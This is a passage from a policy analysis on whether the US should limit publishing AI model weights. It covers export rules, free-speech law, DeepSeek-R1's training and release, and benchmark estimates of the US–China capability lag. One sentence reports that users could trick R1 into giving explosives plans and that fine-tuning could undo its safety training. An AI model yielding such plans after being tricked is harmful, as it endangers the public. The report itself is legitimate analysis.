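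Congress has considered going further. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they take part in a federal testing programme. Posting the weights would presumably count as deployment, so the bill would make publication conditional on taking part. That could amount to a ban for a developer that the government found uncooperative. Hawley's January 2025 bill to cut AI ties with China might also cover open releases. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January 2027.

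States could try to limit publication themselves, but a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a light-touch federal policy.

### The "published" exclusion

The main legal obstacle to a publishing limit is an exclusion in US export regulations that is older than modern AI. The regulations don't apply to most technology or software that is "published", meaning its owner has made it available to the public without restricting how people pass it on. Posting it on a public website is enough, and the owner doesn't need permission first. The exclusion exists so that scientists can publish papers and programmers can share code without applying for export licences, and ECCN 4E091 applied it to weights.

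The exclusion covers a model only once its weights are public. Until then, the government can control the weights like any other unpublished technology. It used this power in the June 2026 order to Anthropic, though Khawam notes that the legal basis for treating access to a hosted model as an export was debated. It is unclear whether a similar order could stop a company from publishing weights. The government would argue that posting the file is an export to everyone, and the company would reply that the exclusion allows it.

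Commerce could settle the question by rewriting the exclusion. The department has already narrowed it for some encryption software and, since 2020, for computer files that let a machine make key parts of a gun. The stated reason in the regulations for the encryption exception is that the government controls such software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". Officials could make the same argument about weights, which people mostly download to run.

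Officials could also limit the publishing of weights quickly. The AI Diffusion rule took effect before the public had commented on it, because the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on an exemption from the usual rulemaking procedure. A publishing limit might therefore need no new act of Congress. This makes the current freedom to publish less secure than the Action Plan's friendly tone suggests.

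The encryption controls are also a discouraging precedent for limits on publishing weights. Through the 1990s, American software companies argued that foreign customers would buy encryption from someone else. In 2000 the government largely gave in and loosened the controls.

### The free-speech objection

Removing the exclusion would invite a challenge under the First Amendment. A rule that requires permission before publication is a "prior restraint", which American courts treat with particular suspicion.

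The closest cases also come from encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because the government wanted him to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

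Weights are a harder case than source code, which people write and read, because a training process produces them and nobody can read them in any ordinary sense. The *Bernstein* panel left open whether its reasoning extended even to machine-readable code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A developer could answer that publishing weights communicates something because researchers study them to learn how models work, but no court has settled whether that is enough.

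If a court followed *Corley*, it would probably apply an intermediate test, under which the government must show that a restriction serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the government must also show that the restriction will relieve the harm "in a direct and material way". The holdout objection would then become a legal argument, because a company that wanted to publish could point to an equivalent Chinese model on Hugging Face and ask what harm the restriction prevented.

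In 1979, the US government won a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information.

But the Supreme Court has also given the government considerable deference on national security. In January 2025, it upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Court accepted the government's predictions about future harm and rejected the argument that the law was invalid because it didn't address other companies' data collection. By the same reasoning, a limit on American weights might be upheld even if Chinese weights remained available, particularly if the government could show that the American model was months ahead. Both sides would then need evidence of the size of the gap.

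## DeepSeek-R1 and the American debate of early 2025

BIS had left open models out of the AI Diffusion rule partly because it judged them weaker than the best closed ones. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's closed o1 on several reasoning tests. Investors, executives and politicians in the United States drew very different conclusions from the release, some much better supported by the evidence than others.

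### What Americans expected of China

Chinese labs had spent the previous two years catching up. As Stanford HAI recounts, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first big US chip controls, and Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not come from China. Many Chinese labs then built their early models on Meta's Llama, which was consistent with NTIA's concern in 2024 about rivals using American weights.

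DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, and in December it published the weights of V3, the model it built R1 on. Specialists were following the company, but Stanford HAI says people in the wider American debate didn't expect its success.

### How R1 learned to reason

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them for each token. It is a "mixture of experts", in which a small router selects which groups of weights to use. This makes V3 much cheaper to train and run than a model of the same size that uses all its weights for every token.

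Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they taught V3's base version to reason by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. DeepSeek used questions whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. The first version, R1-Zero, repeated four steps:

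1. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate attempts, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. A program scores the attempts. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs the model's code on test cases. The model also earns points for using the right format.
3. The program compares each attempt with the rest of the group. An attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
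4. Training adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems, which is why V3 mattered so much.

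At this stage, R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it checked and corrected its own work more often. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. It first fine-tuned V3's base version on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning, this time adding a reward for sticking to one language. It then used the resulting model to write many solutions and kept about 600,000 good ones. After fine-tuning on these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, it ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

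OpenAI had kept o1's method secret, so the DeepSeek-R1 paper was useful to other developers even if they never downloaded the weights. A US limit on publishing weights wouldn't cover papers like this one, whoever wrote them.

### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell the model with almost no conditions. DeepSeek (2025) also announced that developers could train other models on R1's outputs. According to Stanford HAI, V3's original licence had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use, so DeepSeek loosened its terms within a month.

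The company also published six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. It fine-tuned two American Llama models and four Chinese Qwen models on the 800,000 examples from R1's training. DeepSeek claimed that the largest Llama and Qwen versions both matched o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. The Qwen version had less than half as many weights. DeepSeek evidently found American weights useful, but by then it had a Chinese substitute.

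DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source", but it didn't include the training data. In its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave the company a score of zero on explaining how it acquired that data.

In a later version of the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users could trick R1 into giving plans for making explosives, that its better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning could undo its safety training. They rate its built-in safety as moderate, about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with a separate risk-control system. People who download the weights don't have to use that system.

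### R1 beside o1

The scores below are now of historical interest, since newer models have overtaken both R1 and o1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
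| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

*Scores in per cent, as reported by Guo and colleagues.*

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can easily check answers. It was weaker than o1 at science and some practical coding, and much weaker at recalling facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it was hard to get access to o1 in mainland China, so the two companies may have tested their models under different conditions. Some outside confirmation came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model four days after its release, in a ranking that adjusts for writing style.

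The size of the lag depends on which release of o1 is compared with R1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 (Gupta and Reddie 2025, *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*), a little over four months before R1. But the preview was weaker than the version in the table, which dates from 17 December, five weeks before R1. OpenAI had already reported in September that the unreleased full model scored 74 per cent on AIME, so four months is probably the better estimate of DeepSeek's lag.

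If OpenAI had wanted to publish o1's weights and a US law had stopped it, the law would have kept a comparable reasoning model off the internet for between one and four months. OpenAI had no such plan, so the law would not have affected o1. R1's release is also better evidence of the lag between US and Chinese models than of the chance that a lab outside the law's reach will publish its weights. DeepSeek chose to release one model on generous terms, which didn't commit it or any other lab to do the same with the next.

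### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the excitement was about the cost of training V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimated at $5.576 million. Training took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. About 96 per cent of the hours went on the main training run, which took less than two months on 2,048 chips. The rest went on teaching the model to handle longer texts and on fine-tuning.

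DeepSeek said that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and what the company paid for its chips. It doesn't cover R1 either, but the later version of the R1 paper gives a cost of only $294,000 for the reasoning stage, at the same rental rate. That brings the total for both models to about $5.9 million.

The number is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts 2.5 million chip hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. The match doesn't prove that figure is right. Outsiders can count V3's weights, but the prediction also depends on how much text V3 was trained on, which they can't check.

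The popular comparison of DeepSeek's $6 million with American companies' billions set the cost of one training run against the budgets of whole companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, offered a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek-V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older at a good deal less cost. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he counted V3's somewhat weaker performance as another factor of two. A model that cost an eighth as much as the American models had a year earlier would therefore have been on trend.

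Amodei also cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. If the reports were right, V3's training run used about 4 per cent of the company's chips. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and had campaigned for chip controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement. But he also praised its engineering, and his main point about the $5.6 million agrees with DeepSeek's own report.

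### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17 per cent. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* put the loss at $593 billion, more than twice the previous one-day record, which Nvidia had also set. By then DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's US store.

Investors reasoned that if good models were cheap to train, AI companies would need fewer chips, data centres and power stations. Amodei thought this was backwards and called the fall in Nvidia's share price baffling. He argued that companies respond to cheaper training by spending as much or more to build better models, because better models are worth so much. Nvidia's market value passed $4 trillion that July, which supports his view.

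The crash is weak evidence about open weights. V3's weights and cost estimate had been public for a month before the shares fell. An equally cheap closed Chinese model would have raised the same doubts about demand for chips.

### What R1 showed about chip controls

Some commentators concluded that US chip controls had failed. Amodei argued that the controls were meant to stop China from getting the millions of chips he thought the most powerful systems would need by 2026 or 2027, not a few tens of thousands. He said millions would be much harder to smuggle.

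Nvidia designed the H800 for China, slowing the connections between chips to meet the 2022 US export rules. The US government banned its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek probably got its H800s legally before then, so V3 shows how much a skilled lab could do with chips that the first rules allowed. We can't judge from V3 or R1 whether the controls failed, because we would also have to know what DeepSeek could have built without them.

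Amodei's prediction about competition in reasoning is easier to check. He thought several companies could match each other only because this kind of training was new and cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". UK AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability in July 2026 doesn't suggest that the gap opened quickly.

People also disagree about whether the controls pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient. Amodei doubted that they were the main cause. Stanford HAI considers them more important, linking the popularity of the mixture-of-experts design in China to the shortage of chips. The V3 report partly supports this view, because it describes a lot of work on communication between chips, the H800's weak point.

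Amodei argued for tighter chip controls without proposing any limit on publishing weights. A government could adopt either policy without the other, so this debate does not settle whether to restrict weights.

### The case for publishing more

Other Americans concluded that their own companies were too closed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, whatever their nationality, and that DeepSeek had benefited from open work, including Meta's. Supporters of limits could point out that American openness had helped a Chinese lab, and opponents could reply that the lab had then released work Americans could use.

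On 31 January, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different approach to open source. The phrase made headlines, including Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), but the full answer, which Willison (2025) reproduces, was more cautious. Altman said that this was his personal opinion, that some colleagues disagreed, and that it wasn't OpenAI's top priority. In the same session, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*, he expected OpenAI to keep producing better models but with a smaller lead than before.

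The 2025 Just Security article took a position between these enthusiasts and supporters of controls. It accepted that open models could extend American influence, but warned that treating them as part of a contest for national power could lead to a reckless race. It proposed that developers assess each model's risks under independent supervision. Developers would share a model that could help design biological weapons only with vetted researchers and publish most other models. This would burden ordinary releases much less than a general export control. But for the riskiest models, the proposal still faces the holdout problem because it depends on foreign labs showing the same restraint.

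### Senator Hawley's bill

Nine days after R1 came out, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, the most sweeping proposal of the period. It would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to China, starting 180 days after it became law. Wilful violations would carry the criminal penalties of US export law, which go up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also bar Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions or investing in Chinese AI.

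The bill's import ban would apply to Americans who downloaded Chinese models, and its export ban could also stop Americans from publishing their own. Gupta and Reddie argue that if an American researcher posted a model online and a Chinese university downloaded it, the bill would treat this as an export. Unlike the AI Diffusion rule, the bill's export ban has no exception for published material. Since nobody can control who downloads a public file, the safest course for an American developer would have been to publish nothing.

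The ban would have applied to far more than frontier models. As Gupta and Reddie point out, one part of the bill's definition of AI covers almost any software that uses computation to determine an outcome. Chinese engineers also contribute to PyTorch, the free software that most American labs use to train models, so the import ban could have applied to it too.

Under these restrictions, people outside the United States could still have downloaded R1. Americans who already had it could arguably have kept using it, because the central ban was on importing Chinese models. But American developers would have lost the freedom to publish competing models. This is a clear example of the harm described in the holdout objection.

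Hawley's office (2025) described DeepSeek as a "data-harvesting" model and said that money and data flowing to Chinese AI would be used against the United States. This is a reasonable worry about DeepSeek's app, which sends users' messages to the company, but a copy of R1 on an American company's own server needn't send anything to DeepSeek.

Gupta and Reddie predicted in February 2025 that Hawley's bill wouldn't pass without heavy changes, and it made no progress. AIP's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025) lists no cosponsors, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) records nothing after the bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. By September 2026, Hawley was pressing for a vote on a different AI bill, written with Senator Blumenthal, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol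 Hill* (2026).

### Bans on government devices

Narrower measures had more success. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state employees' devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. That month, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed a similar ban for federal devices.

These limits on use addressed the data problem directly, because the app sends messages to servers in China. They did little about the weights, since a government contractor could still build a product on R1. In July 2026, Senator Tom Cotton was still asking for broader restrictions on contractors' use of Chinese models, according to Prokerala's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*.

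### OpenAI's answer

In August 2025, a little over six months after R1, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman's remarks in January make it plausible that they were a direct response to DeepSeek. When Fortune (2025) asked industry insiders about OpenAI's plans that spring, they gave several other reasons. They said that business customers wanted models they could adapt and inspect, and that a company with a shrinking lead had less to gain from keeping everything closed. DeepSeek had helped shrink that lead, so its influence is hard to separate from the other reasons.

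The holdout objection usually concerns what Chinese labs would do if American labs stopped publishing weights, but in the case of gpt-oss, Chinese releases seem to have made OpenAI more willing to publish. They also made publication easier to justify, because OpenAI included them in the baseline for its risk assessment. But OpenAI didn't publish its best models, so the competition changed what it released without making it give up its lead.

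Gpt-oss didn't clearly restore American leadership in open models. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, according to Stanford HAI. But only three of those releases, one from Moonshot and two from Alibaba, scored higher than gpt-oss-120b on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests.

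## What benchmarks show about the capability lag

The delay a US publishing limit could achieve depends partly on how long Chinese developers take to match an American model. Before Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six months is a common figure in the debate, but 2026 estimates range from a couple of weeks to ten months. Much of the spread comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

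### How to measure a lag

Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks. Each benchmark is narrow, so the research group Epoch AI combines many into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the lag, researchers find when American models first reached the best Chinese open model's score.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on 18 November. The American frontier therefore passed K2.6's level in November, and K2.6 was five months behind at release.

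The same scores could also support a lag of eight months, because K2.6 beat GPT-5, which was eight months old by then, but not Gemini 3 Pro. The five-month figure counts from when American models were last no better than K2.6. Chinese open models took eight months to match one particular American model, which is closer to what L means in the formula for a limit's delay. If a law had stopped OpenAI from publishing GPT-5's weights, people would have waited about eight months for an open Chinese model with the same score.

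Epoch uses the first approach. It repeats the comparison for every day in a period and averages the results, because a model falls further behind between releases. From January to late May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

That average uses a lenient test of catching up. The scores are uncertain (the range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159), so Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of those runs. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months. Converting points into months gives a similar figure. The average gap was 8 points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which makes the gap about seven months. Six or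 seven months is therefore a better estimate than four of how long an open model takes to draw level.

### Estimates from 2026

CAISI, the US government's testing body, estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

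CAISI doesn't simply average the percentages. It uses a method from exam design called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, with the five subjects weighted equally. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI scales ability so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies the odds by about 14, so it would have a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 solved half the time.

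The next leading Chinese model did better. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model Z.ai published in June was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open one. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open models makes almost no difference after July 2024.

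METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures "time horizons". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model would complete half the time. METR has measured few Chinese models. The newest Chinese model on its public list, last updated in May 2026, was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* gives its horizon as 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which would put it eight months behind.

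The second-to-last row in the table comes from an older comparison by Epoch AI. That comparison covers all Chinese models, open or closed, and counts two models as tied if their scores are within one point of each other.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
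| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI | All Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| METR | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | About 8 |

*The METR row combines METR's method with the commenter's figure.*

Six months is a fair summary of these numbers, though a little low for tests that developers couldn't prepare for. Choosing a different lag estimate changes the case for a limit only moderately. If the chance that a Chinese lab publishes is 0.8, the average delay over 24 months is 8 months with a four-month lag and 11.2 months with an eight-month lag.

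### Public and private tests

DeepSeek's own report implied a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them used non-public questions. The scores below show how much the choice of benchmark matters.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
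|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language; private) | 44 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private) | 46 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 74 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research-level science) | 74 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 90 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 97 | 100 |

*Scores in per cent, from CAISI's tests.*

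One explanation is that Chinese labs tune their models to well-known tests, or fail to keep the questions out of their training data. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than closed American labs, because they want to appear close behind. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to this alone, and calls the models strong.

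Another explanation is that the easier tests are too easy to show the full gap between the models. GPT-5.5 answered every question on the mathematics contest correctly, so its three-point lead over V4 would be no larger even if it were much better at harder mathematics. The private tests in the table are also hard, which makes it difficult to separate the two explanations.

The private tests may exaggerate the gap. *How far behind are open models* notes that people who run private tests often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, to keep the questions secret, and that hosting errors can lower the scores. Closed models could also look better than they are because OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath problems and users of closed models have exposed ARC puzzles to the companies that run those models. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own servers,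 and it still found lags of eight months for V4 and six months for GLM-5.2.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage of the score, which is less precise than it sounds. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. A percentage gap shrinks as all models approach full marks, even if the weaker ones are still as many months behind. On GPQA Diamond, V4 scored 6 points less than GPT-5.5 but got more than twice as many questions wrong.

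### Whether the gap is closing

Chinese models gained a lot of ground between 2023 and early 2025. According to Epoch AI, none beat GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until May 2024. That 14-month lag was the longest in Epoch's data. Meta's Llama kept the lag shorter for open models as a whole in those years, so figures for "open" and "Chinese" models are not interchangeable before mid-2024.

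The lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025, according to *How far behind are open models*, and then grew again. No Chinese model beat the score of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, until Kimi K2.5 did so nine months later, in January 2026. Epoch AI's average lag for open models also rose slightly, from three months in its October 2025 estimate to four in the first five months of 2026. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) read CAISI's chart of V4 and its predecessors as showing a widening gap.

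Kimi K3 seemed to reverse this in July 2026. It came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, slightly behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which quotes him, put the gap at a couple of weeks.

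K3's results varied greatly between tests, though. It ranked first on a website where people vote for the better of two web-page designs, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 48 points means that voters would prefer K3's work about 57 per cent of the time. But K3 solved only about 39 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems on which some American models scored close to 90 per cent, as The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

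The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If so, K3 was about as capable as the trend suggested a Chinese model would be in July, and people were surprised mostly by its results on the tests where it did best.

The most favourable result for Chinese labs came in October. Willison (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three other leading American models at 53. On this index, the lag was only the time since Opus 5.5's release. K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public, but Moonshot promised to publish them by 4 November.

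Artificial Analysis's index may not distinguish well between models that score in the low 50s, however. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point less than GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many weights. Willison called the small model "truly astonishing", and it may be.

Open models lagged further on less familiar tests in the same months. In September, they were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test with questions about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. The evidence fits a lag that has fluctuated between about four and ten months since early 2025 better than one that is steadily disappearing. K3.1 Pro could be the start of a real change, but one index is not enough to establish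 that.

### Which American models to compare

All these figures compare Chinese models with the best American models available to customers. American *open* models can be behind Chinese ones. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 in August 2025, while a Qwen model that Alibaba had published 11 days earlier scored 145.8. A limit on gpt-oss would therefore not have delayed general capability, just as it would not have delayed biological knowledge.

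Including closed Chinese models in the comparison makes little difference. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview came out on the same day as the open Kimi K2.6 and scored slightly lower. This could change if Chinese labs began to keep their best models closed.

Epoch acknowledges that its estimates of the lag may be too low because the leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a Chinese lab that is six months behind the public frontier is nine months behind what the company has. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, which would offset some of the difference.

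RANE noted that the July rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos, which the public could not yet use. CAISI tested an early version, Mythos Preview, and its results suggest that leaving Mythos out made little difference to comparisons of general ability. Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent on PortBench, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and 42 for GLM-5.2. However, Mythos Preview had a much larger lead over public models in turning software flaws into working attacks.

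A publishing limit would not directly affect a model that its developer considers too dangerous even to sell. But unreleased models still matter in the rivalry with China, at least if the US government can use them or the labs use them to build better ones. Public benchmarks therefore understate the American advantage by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

### What a month of lag is worth

A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leading model is, because that also depends on how fast models improve. METR's time horizons give one way to convert months into capability. If horizons double every D months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of:

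2^(L/D)

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table shows how the shorter doubling time affects a given lag.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
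| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 6.9 times |

*How many times longer the leading model's tasks are.*

When progress speeds up, a constant lag in months can mean a widening gap in capability. Suppose the best American model can do 16-hour tasks half the time. A Chinese model six months behind would manage tasks of almost nine hours at the older pace of progress, but only five hours at the newer one. To keep the ratio between the two task lengths at 1.8, as it was at the older pace, Chinese labs would have had to cut their lag from six months to about three.

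The conversion assumes that Chinese models follow the American curve a fixed number of months later, and that their lag in time horizon is the same as their lag on general indexes. METR has tested too few Chinese models to confirm either assumption, but Epoch's index supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, so each month of lag after that meant a gap of almost twice as many points as before.

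When progress is faster, defenders with a six-month delay still have only six months to prepare for criminals, and they may have more to prepare for. But a six-month lead over a rival state is a bigger advantage for the United States than it was in early 2025, which strengthens the case for keeping the best American weights from China's government.

### What benchmarks leave out

A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use to someone who needs it to work every time. The same commenter put Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon at 58 minutes for 50 per cent reliability and 15 minutes for 80 per cent. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99 per cent reliability, because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

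METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a program can check the result, and nobody needs to know the project's history. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than with automatic checks. If Chinese labs prepare their models more narrowly for tasks that a program can score, they could be further behind in ordinary work than on any benchmark. *How far behind are open models* suggests this is likely, since the big closed labs have more business customers to learn from, but describes it as speculation.

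The lag hardly matters to users who only need a model that is good enough, including criminals with modest goals. One software developer who commented on the same analysis has access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses a small Qwen model for routine coding because it forces closer supervision. Willison says a model of that size can run on a reasonably powerful laptop.

General scores are an especially poor guide to dangerous skills. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the same month, found the model significantly less capable at hacking than the best American models.

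## What government tests show about danger and safeguards

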